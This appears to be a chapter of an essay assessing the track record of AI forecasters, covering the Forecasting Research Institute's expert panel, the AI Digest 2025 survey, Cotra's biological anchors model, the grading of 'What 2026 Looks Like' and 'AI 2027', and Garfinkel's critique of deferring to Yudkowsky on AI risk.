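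More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One depends on a single person's opinion: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The domain experts put the chance that he will at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. If he does, the result will favour the domain experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will barely distinguish the two groups.

### A panel of 339 specialists

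The tournament collected AI forecasts only once, before most people had used a chatbot. In June 2025 the institute began surveying a larger group every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they sought the people policymakers would be most likely to consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies, researchers at policy institutes and people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. They therefore selected panelists for their prominence, as a government would, and assess their forecasting skill only later.

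| Profession | Members | Examples of who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Policy researchers | 119 | Staff of organisations such as Brookings and RAND |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors |
| AI industry staff | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |

The panel includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts are policy researchers or economists. A headline about what "AI experts" expect, if based on this panel, therefore mostly reflects the views of people who study AI's effects rather than build it.

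The panel's design fixes several problems of earlier surveys. Panelists know in advance how each question will resolve, and they earn more for accurate forecasts. The specialists spent a median of 44 minutes on each monthly survey, the superforecasters 90 and the public 29. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the median can't come simply from surveying different people.

The panel may still be unrepresentative. Only 3.5% of the industry staff on the recruitment list took part (57 of 1,640), compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the results to match the people they had originally set out to recruit, and the main findings stayed the same. But the adjustment could only correct for traits they could observe, such as profession. If some engineers declined because their employers' unreleased systems had already made the questions look out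 of date, the adjusted results would still underrepresent their views.

In the first three surveys, the differences between professions, including economists and company staff, were small. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were statistically significant, when chance would produce about 20. Most groups had roughly 70 people, so the surveys could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more, and moderate differences could exist. But profession clearly explains little of the disagreement, which is large. A quarter of the specialists expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs discovered with AI, and another quarter expected less than 10%. If economists and computer scientists give similar answers on average, a government can't work out which of these forecasts to believe by asking one profession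 instead of the other.

The institute described three scenarios for 2030 to the specialists, including a "rapid" one in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. It asked them what share of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality, and their answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this widely quoted figure as the chance that the scenario would happen. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 23%, even if he is also certain that the scenario won't happen. The institute corrected its description after readers pointed this out.

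### The panel's date for AGI

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists themselves agree that it exists.

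The median specialist gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People who quote the specialists' 2050 date for AGI often leave out its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. The specialists put the chance of that at 80%, so their 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under that condition becomes a 40% chance overall. The same calculation puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may not come from the same people, but it summarizes the panel's view better than "AGI by 2050".

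This forecast is also about 15 years later than the 2042 forecast AI Impacts obtained in December 2024 for high-level machine intelligence, even though that term also covers physical work. The two surveys asked different people, and AI Impacts asked about feasibility, whereas this panel was asked about a product on sale.

The superforecasters no longer seem slower than the specialists to expect AI progress. The panel answered the same question twice, nine months apart, rating how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among people who answered both times, the specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, closing about half the gap. The superforecasters may have learned from events faster or had more to correct.

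### Forecasts that events have begun to check

Most of the panel's questions resolve in 2030 or later, but two of its short-term forecasts already met new results within weeks.

In November and December 2025, a Forecasting Research Institute panel forecast the best score on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median specialist expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast about five years early. The institute concluded that the median specialist was substantially underestimating progress.

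A reader's comment makes the result less dramatic. The section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% was five problems. The four best earlier systems had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question was about the best score by any system, so many systems had a chance to get lucky. The specialists lost by a wide margin, but that margin overstates how much the systems had improved.

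The second forecast was about a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the longest software tasks that a system can complete at a given success rate, where a task's length is the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among the specialists, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

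On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast and close to those of the specialists and superforecasters, with more than seven months of the year left. A few panelists may have seen the result before answering, since the survey stayed open until 11 May. The specialists' and superforecasters' forecasts could still be about right if nothing much better appears by December, but another large improvement would make both too low.

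The panel also forecast when a system would manage tasks of eight hours or more at the same success rate. The median specialist gave even odds of this happening by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. The specialists' forecast for the end of 2026 implies that task length was doubling about every seven months, a pace that would take it past eight hours around September 2027. Their later date therefore assumes that progress will slow sharply after 2026. The cost of computing power, among other things, may justify that assumption, but the specialists departed further from the recent trend on this question than the superforecasters did.

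## People who specialise in forecasting AI

AI researchers know the technology and superforecasters have practised forecasting, but until recently very few people combined the two as a job. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *AI timelines* (2021) that no field of experts studied when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at more than 10%, by 2060 at about 50% and by 2100 at about two-thirds.

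Karnofsky argued that no existing academic field covers AI forecasting. Comparing AI systems with brains takes neuroscience, estimating what it will cost to train them takes curve-fitting, and judging whether they could make the economy grow explosively takes economic history. He also doubted that the work would suit an academic field, because he saw it as more like predicting who will win an election than like political science. He warned against leaving the forecasts to AI researchers alone, which he compared to relying on solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change.

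Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular, but he gave three reasons not to wait, as a sceptic might, until hundreds of experts have criticised each other's forecasts and reached a consensus. First, if the forecasts are right, each year of preparation is valuable, as it would have been before the COVID-19 pandemic. Second, taking the idea seriously is the best way to attract critics who could refute it. Third, people who always wait for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important idea.

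The first and third reasons are about how to act, and they hold even if the forecasts are poor. The second is weaker as support for the forecasts themselves. Karnofsky relied on reports that mostly came from his own organisation, which also commissioned the outside reviews. Some reviewers disagreed strongly with parts of the reports, but he was encouraged that none found a fatal flaw. However, a few commissioned reviews test the reports less severely than years of criticism from rivals would.

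AI forecasting is now closer to being a profession. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that studies trends in AI, reports that in 2025 it published more than a hundred pieces of work and raised over $10 million. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, plans to revise its predicted dates every quarter. People in these organisations make forecasts for a living, and some of their forecasts can now be checked against events.

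### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the online publication AI Digest invited people to predict how AI would change by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The 421 respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but 80% of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

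They were therefore neither typical AI researchers nor typical forecasters. Epoch AI describes their outlook as common among people who work on AI safety.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
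| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast to be about right or fairly close on four benchmarks and much too low on Cybench. Some respondents had expected AI companies to withhold high Cybench scores, because these might reveal that their systems could carry out cyberattacks. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error, so its verdict on that benchmark now looks generous. The OSWorld team also changed most of the tasks midway through the year, so the scores are hard to compare.

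The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24% by OpenAI's own measurement. The median forecast was around 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled out when Epoch AI combined the two groups.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and a little over a third did. These ranges were fairly well calibrated, with 70% containing the result on Cybench, 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and shares in between on the other benchmarks. But everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome, so the hundreds of ranges amount to only a handful of tests. Epoch AI also did not report how well simply extending each benchmark's trend would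 have scored, so the survey shows that the forecasts were accurate but not how much skill they took.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

Respondents did less well on questions about AI's risks and effects. OpenAI rated the danger from its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and the survey asked whether each rating would rise. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question had no answer. On the three that resolved, the median forecasts have a Brier score of

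$$\frac{(1-0.60)^2+(1-0.65)^2+(1-0.30)^2}{3}\approx 0.26$$

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question, where respondents underestimated how much AI could help non-experts. Three questions are very few, and OpenAI sets its own ratings, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology.

The largest error was about revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the figure at the end of that year nearer $6.4 billion. If respondents had expected the same growth from that figure, they would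 have said about $22 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold in a year.

They also thought that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. These respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone, yet they underestimated sales and overestimated public alarm.

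### Who scored best

Two well-known specialists did well in the survey. Ajeya Cotra, who has researched AI timelines for years, came third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top performer in forecasting contests, came fourteenth. Two respondents picked at random would have had about a one in a thousand chance of both finishing in the top fourteen. But this calculation overstates the evidence, because Epoch AI mentions the two as examples of respondents with serious credentials and does not list every such respondent's result.

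Third place also did not require accurate forecasts. Cotra reviewed her answers in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had expected too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She had predicted revenue of about $17 billion, hardly better than the median forecast.

Epoch AI compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second averaged 0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

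Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, so the one with the better date won't necessarily make better one-year forecasts. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for much later dates than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI gives them as an example of a disagreement over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, and more accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle that disagreement.

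### The biological anchors model

Cotra is best known for a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that used a comparison with the human brain, the "biological anchor", to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She first used the usual patterns in training computation to estimate how much it would take to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks that people do. She then estimated when that much computation would be cheap enough for someone to buy.

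In simplified form, the second step multiplies three quantities:

$$E_t = S_t \times H_t \times A_t$$

Here $S_t$ is the money a developer will spend on training a system in year $t$, $H_t$ is the computation that a dollar buys, and $A_t$ is the factor by which better algorithms increase what each unit of computation can achieve. Transformative AI becomes affordable when $E_t$ reaches the amount estimated in the first step. Karnofsky summarised the results as a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, according to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*.

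Scott Alexander later compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since, in a retrospective that a reader quotes in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Her figures for spending and the price of computation held up well, which he calls impressive because they more or less anticipated the boom in giant data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and by his account they improved by 200%.

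Suppose that spending and cheaper chips together multiply the available computation by 1.5 each year, and that transformative AI needs a million times today's amount. If algorithms improve by 30% a year, effective computation grows by a factor of 1.95 each year and reaches that level in about 21 years. If they improve by 200% a year, it grows by a factor of 4.5 and takes about 9 years. An error in one input can therefore more than double the forecast time, even if the other two are right.

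Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress came mainly from a single study, which measured how quickly researchers had reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. AlexNet's task was easy by then, while the most advanced AI systems work on hard ones. Cotra had said she was less sure of this figure than of any other input. Alexander adds that several smaller errors, including leaving out changes in how long developers train their systems, all pushed the date later as well.

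He partly agrees with an earlier critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had pointed out that the results of a model with many parts can depend on one or two inputs, some of them little more than guesses. That general objection has held up better than Nostalgebraist's main criticism, which was about a different input, the one for computer hardware, and was wrong.

A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, suggested a less charitable explanation in the comments. The reader thought that social pressure had largely fixed the answer in advance, and that if Cotra had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that she had little room to choose the figure because only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. The reader answered that when Cotra later moved her dates earlier, she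 listed about five changes to the model, none of them simply a higher figure for algorithms, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. Neither side can prove its case, and the reader did not accuse Cotra of deliberate deception.

No one can yet say whether the 2050 date is right, but these reviews show that an important input was far too low and that correcting it makes the model's forecast earlier. Critics could learn less from most forecasts of AGI. If a researcher writes only "around 2050", nobody can find a mistake before then. Cotra published her inputs separately, so events could show within a few years that one of them was wrong.

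### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, forecasts by writing stories. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", which describes each year from 2022 to 2026. He described a year he thought plausible, then wrote the next one as if it had happened that way.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* with its author, Daniel Kokotajlo. He had expected that by 2025 developers would stop boasting about the size of their models and work on letting them run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating AI systems. That is close to what happened, although people now call these systems agents. He also foresaw hype and growing revenue in 2023, and thought that AI assistants would become useful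 in 2026.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China in 2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | The shortage got worse, and most new factories were late |
| AI learns to play the negotiation game *Diplomacy* well in 2025, on the way to useful agents | An AI did this in 2022, and agents came from training on mathematics, code and web research instead |
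| By 2026, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet into separate political camps | This mostly did not happen |

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades every prediction for the first three years. Its totals contain two small addition errors, which are corrected in the last row here.

| Year | Totally correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Totally incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
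| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that proved totally correct fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Errors should accumulate when each year of a story builds on the one before. Even so, 19 totally correct predictions out of 35 is impressive for an essay this detailed.

The grading of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay can't be turned into a measure of forecasting skill. He gave no probabilities, so a prediction he was nearly sure of counts the same as a guess, and the grader had no baseline to compare his results with. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers returned to this essay partly because so much of it came true. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. In a 2022 comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting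 track records*, he wrote that he thought his AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but that he had little track record and outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus.

### "AI 2027" and the authors who graded it

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and several colleagues published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading company, speeds up AI research, and surpasses humans at everything by the end of 2027. Lifland has a more conventional record than Kokotajlo. He ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, according to the biographies the two published with the scenario.

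Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the story's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing, and that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. Lifland's own median for AI that can do all of a company's programming was 2030, so the date in the title was not the authors' shared best guess. People who treat "AI 2027" as a single prediction that will prove right or wrong at the end of 2027 therefore misread it, though the authors chose a title that makes this mistake easy.

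Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 themselves, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They gave each result as a "pace", where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. In the scenario, the leading company reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which suggests a pace of roughly one third.

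| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |

Overall, they put the pace at about 65%. To turn a pace into a date, they stretch the time since publication:

$$\text{new date} = 2025.25 + \frac{\text{scenario date} - 2025.25}{\text{pace}}$$

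The 2025.25 stands for the start of April 2025. At a pace of 65%, the events of 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep it from dominating. Without this grouping, the mean pace across the predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%. For the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, the pace was 104% against one version of their forecast but 66% against the line on their published graph, which contained an error. They had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, which made later progress look slower.

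The authors do not seem to have graded themselves leniently, since they preferred the averaging method that made the scenario look worse. But someone else might have graded differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a reader's assessment from the autumn of 2025, put reality only about a month behind the scenario after roughly six months, or at about 83% of its pace.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its own estimate to 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from a change of method. The group dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which was one of the clearest misses. It also dropped some older predictions about computing power, most of which had been on pace. One of the scenario's newer predictions was that China would consolidate its AI companies in mid-2026, and the group sees no sign of that.

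Progress close to the pace in "AI 2027" so far is much better evidence for the first half of its story than for the second. The 2025 chapters could largely extend trends in revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. The 2027 chapters depend on AI doing most AI research and speeding it up enormously, which has no precedent. Kokotajlo told Collier that "AI 2027" covers less time than his earlier essay but more technological change, which should make it harder to get right.

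### Three methods that share their guesses

The AI Futures Project now uses three methods to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. It extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of AI companies, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident.

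The simplest version of the speed-up method shows how much rests on judgement. If AI makes programmers $u$ times as fast, the method assumes that $u-1$ doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that $u$ is now 2, that $u-1$ doubles every 5 months, and that AI can replace programmers when $u$ reaches 20. The wait is then

$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\text{ months}$$

or until about May 2028. But evidence about the current speed-up varies widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low, while Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 4 on average. A starting value of 4 would shorten the wait to 13 months, and 1.2 would lengthen it to 33. As with biological anchors, one uncertain number can move the answer by more than a year.

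The three methods also rely on guesses by the same few people, so their dates support each other less than three independent ones would. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, who both thought progress was slower than the staff surveys implied. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admits it may have subconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed its existing views.

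The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. Their dates became later during 2025, but in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasts therefore avoid the one-way drift of the AI Impacts surveys, though people with no skill can also revise in both directions.

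### Frequent practice, but not on arrival dates

Specialists can now find out quickly that a forecast was wrong, as Cotra did in 2026. On 14 January she predicted that by the end of the year, the best AI system would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, and she raised that to allow for recent acceleration. A system that appeared in February had already reached an estimated 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by December. She based this revision on a very uncertain estimate, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours.

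She had also given five tasks an 80% chance of being within AI's abilities by the end of 2026, and five harder ones a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her view of them as of mid-August.

| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* like a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
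| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Not yet | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not yet |
| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an outstanding text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Disputed |

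Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected. But her probabilities could still turn out to be well calibrated. They implied that about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones would be done by December, and three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones were done by August. She relied heavily on two AI systems to help score the tasks, and several of the verdicts are subjective.

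Specialists in AI forecasting regularly predict next year's benchmark scores and publish their mistakes, which is the best reason to listen to them on that question. This kind of practice can produce expertise, and they get more of it than superforecasters who only occasionally face a question about AI or researchers who answer a survey once. However, their record is still only a year or two long and includes large errors about revenue.

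They also form a small circle. Lifland co-founded AI Digest and helped Epoch AI interpret AI Digest's survey. Cotra now works at METR, which produces the measurements that she and the AI Futures Project both try to predict. Kokotajlo drew on Cotra's analysis of growing models in his 2021 essay. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion. People often choose this work because they already think AI may soon be dangerous. Meteorologists also share data and read each other's work, but they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. AI forecasters have no comparable way to discover a shared mistake about the date of AGI.

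Forecasters who share the same data still disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil debated the question in a dialogue called *AI Timelines*. All three discussed the possibility that a surge of spending would speed up AI for a few years. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would probably arrive before the surge ended, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive afterwards. Erdil expected a series of unforeseen obstacles and thought Kokotajlo had barely allowed for them. Another year of benchmark scores will do little to show who is right. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubt that anyone will know, even by the end of 2026, whether the rapid acceleration described in "AI 2027" will begin the following year.

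## Whether Eliezer Yudkowsky's long study earned deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky has probably spent more time thinking about the dangers of AI than anyone else, but he has made very few forecasts that anyone can score. He began writing about powerful future technologies in the 1990s and co-founded the institute that became MIRI. By 2022 he was saying publicly that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with what people want, was virtually certain to kill everyone. His case helps show how far long study alone can justify trusting someone's forecasts.

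Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that people should not defer to Yudkowsky on AI risk more than to any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, himself thought that misaligned AI might deserve more attention than any other threat to humanity's survival, and he put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, but he objected to people becoming much more frightened mainly because Yudkowsky was. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky had never asked anyone to defer to him.

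### Garfinkel's examples

Garfinkel listed five beliefs that he considered dramatic and overconfident.

| Date | What Yudkowsky believed | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive suddenly by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | His small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team didn't build one |
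| 2008 | A small team with a few deep insights and little computing power would build an AI that rewrote itself and soon transformed the world | Progress has required huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | AI had roughly a 50% chance of causing catastrophe | The arguments had important gaps and relied on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| 2016 | A theorem about consistent preferences helps to show how advanced AI will behave | Later analysis suggests that it implies little or nothing about this |

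As a sixth example, he said that Yudkowsky had never, to his knowledge, publicly taken these mistakes into account.

Events have settled only the first two. The third comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and data. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side fits the past decade better, but he notes that Hanson also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end.

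Garfinkel's account of this debate makes Yudkowsky sound more extreme than he was, unless you read the footnote. Garfinkel describes him as suggesting that the economy could plausibly grow by a factor of 10^20 in little more than a week. According to the footnote, Yudkowsky answered that such growth "doesn't sound right" except perhaps at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of slower progress first. As Garfinkel says, that is still an extraordinary forecast.

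### How much the examples prove

Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He hadn't fully read some of the works he discussed, and he thought there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something. He later explained that he had read many old papers and mailing-list discussions, formed the impression that a dramatic and confident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and picked the first examples that came to mind. He also conceded that he hadn't done enough to support his main claim about deference, and said he might drop the 2016 example.

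A list of only someone's errors can't show how often they are wrong. Anyone who publishes bold ideas for more than twenty years will have a few bad ones, and a critic could probably draw up a similar list for most of Yudkowsky's peers. The examples do support the more limited conclusion that Yudkowsky had already been confident that a new technology would soon cause extinction, and had been wrong.

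Yudkowsky's age at the time weakens even that conclusion. He was about 20 in 1999, and he has disowned everything he wrote before 2003. One critic compared the nanotechnology prediction to a foolish high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within about a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. Garfinkel has a point, but setting aside Yudkowsky's early work removes both of the predictions that clearly failed. Whether the other three failed depends on how one judges arguments that are still in dispute.

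The sixth example also needs qualifying, because Yudkowsky does acknowledge some mistakes. He has admitted that he wouldn't have predicted the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing AI that beat a world champion in 2016, and that he lost money betting against its rapid improvement. This mistake isn't on Garfinkel's list, however.

### Being early about a neglected problem

Yudkowsky's defenders said that Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's greatest success, which was warning about AI when almost nobody else did. Prominent academics now share his concern. One commenter compared him to someone who warned of nuclear war five years before anyone started building the bombs.

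The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, who made the most forceful reply, called a mixed record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He thought most people without such a record had avoided embarrassment by making no large claims, so searching for past errors rewards those who say little or repeat the consensus and punishes those who supply the ideas that everyone else later discusses. He thought hindsight made this worse, because arguments look obvious once someone has made them. He regarded the effective altruism community's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade as much better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list.

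Being early is evidence of good judgement about which problems matter. But Garfinkel pointed out that the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Some people are early because they are more confident than the evidence warrants, and pioneers may become attached to their ideas. The community's shift is also weaker evidence if many of its members were deferring to Yudkowsky, since, as Goldman argued, copied agreement adds little. Most people who came to share the concern did not adopt his probability. The AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave medians of 5% or 10%, which support taking the danger seriously but are far from near certainty.

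Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He thought the remedy was to correct for that and then give the corrected view substantial weight, because a coherent picture of the future is rare and more useful than a set of separate probabilities. He gave an example in which Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the key claims behind a research programme and everyone else gives them 10%. Ngo halves the 90% to allow for overconfidence and gives the result 30% of the total weight:

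$$0.3\times0.45+0.7\times0.10\approx 0.21$$

The programme now looks about twice as promising as it did at 10%. But this result depends on the 30% weight, which Garfinkel and Ngo disagreed about. With a weight of 5%, the same calculation gives about 12%, hardly more than the original 10%.

Another commenter objected that the exact probability can matter enormously. Preventing pandemics that could end humanity matters only if we survive AI, so a 99.99% chance that AI kills everyone would make that work worth a ten-thousandth of what it would be worth without the risk from AI. A 50% chance would make it worth half. Ngo answered that anyone who borrows Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also borrow his pessimism about whether spending money on AI safety helps. That is a good reason not to take the estimate out of context, but it doesn't make the estimate more reliable.

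### What counts as a track record

A month before Garfinkel's post, Jotto999 had argued that Yudkowsky implied he had a great forecasting record when he had none. In Jotto999's view, a real record consists of predictions published in advance, worded clearly enough for people to agree on what happened, stated as probabilities, and made often enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for changing their minds in predictable ways, but had not published forecasts to compare with theirs. Jotto999 likened him to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls.

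Yudkowsky had said he avoided giving dates because he worried that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, and that discussing dates was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 answered that practice improves people's stated probabilities, and that Yudkowsky couldn't know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them.

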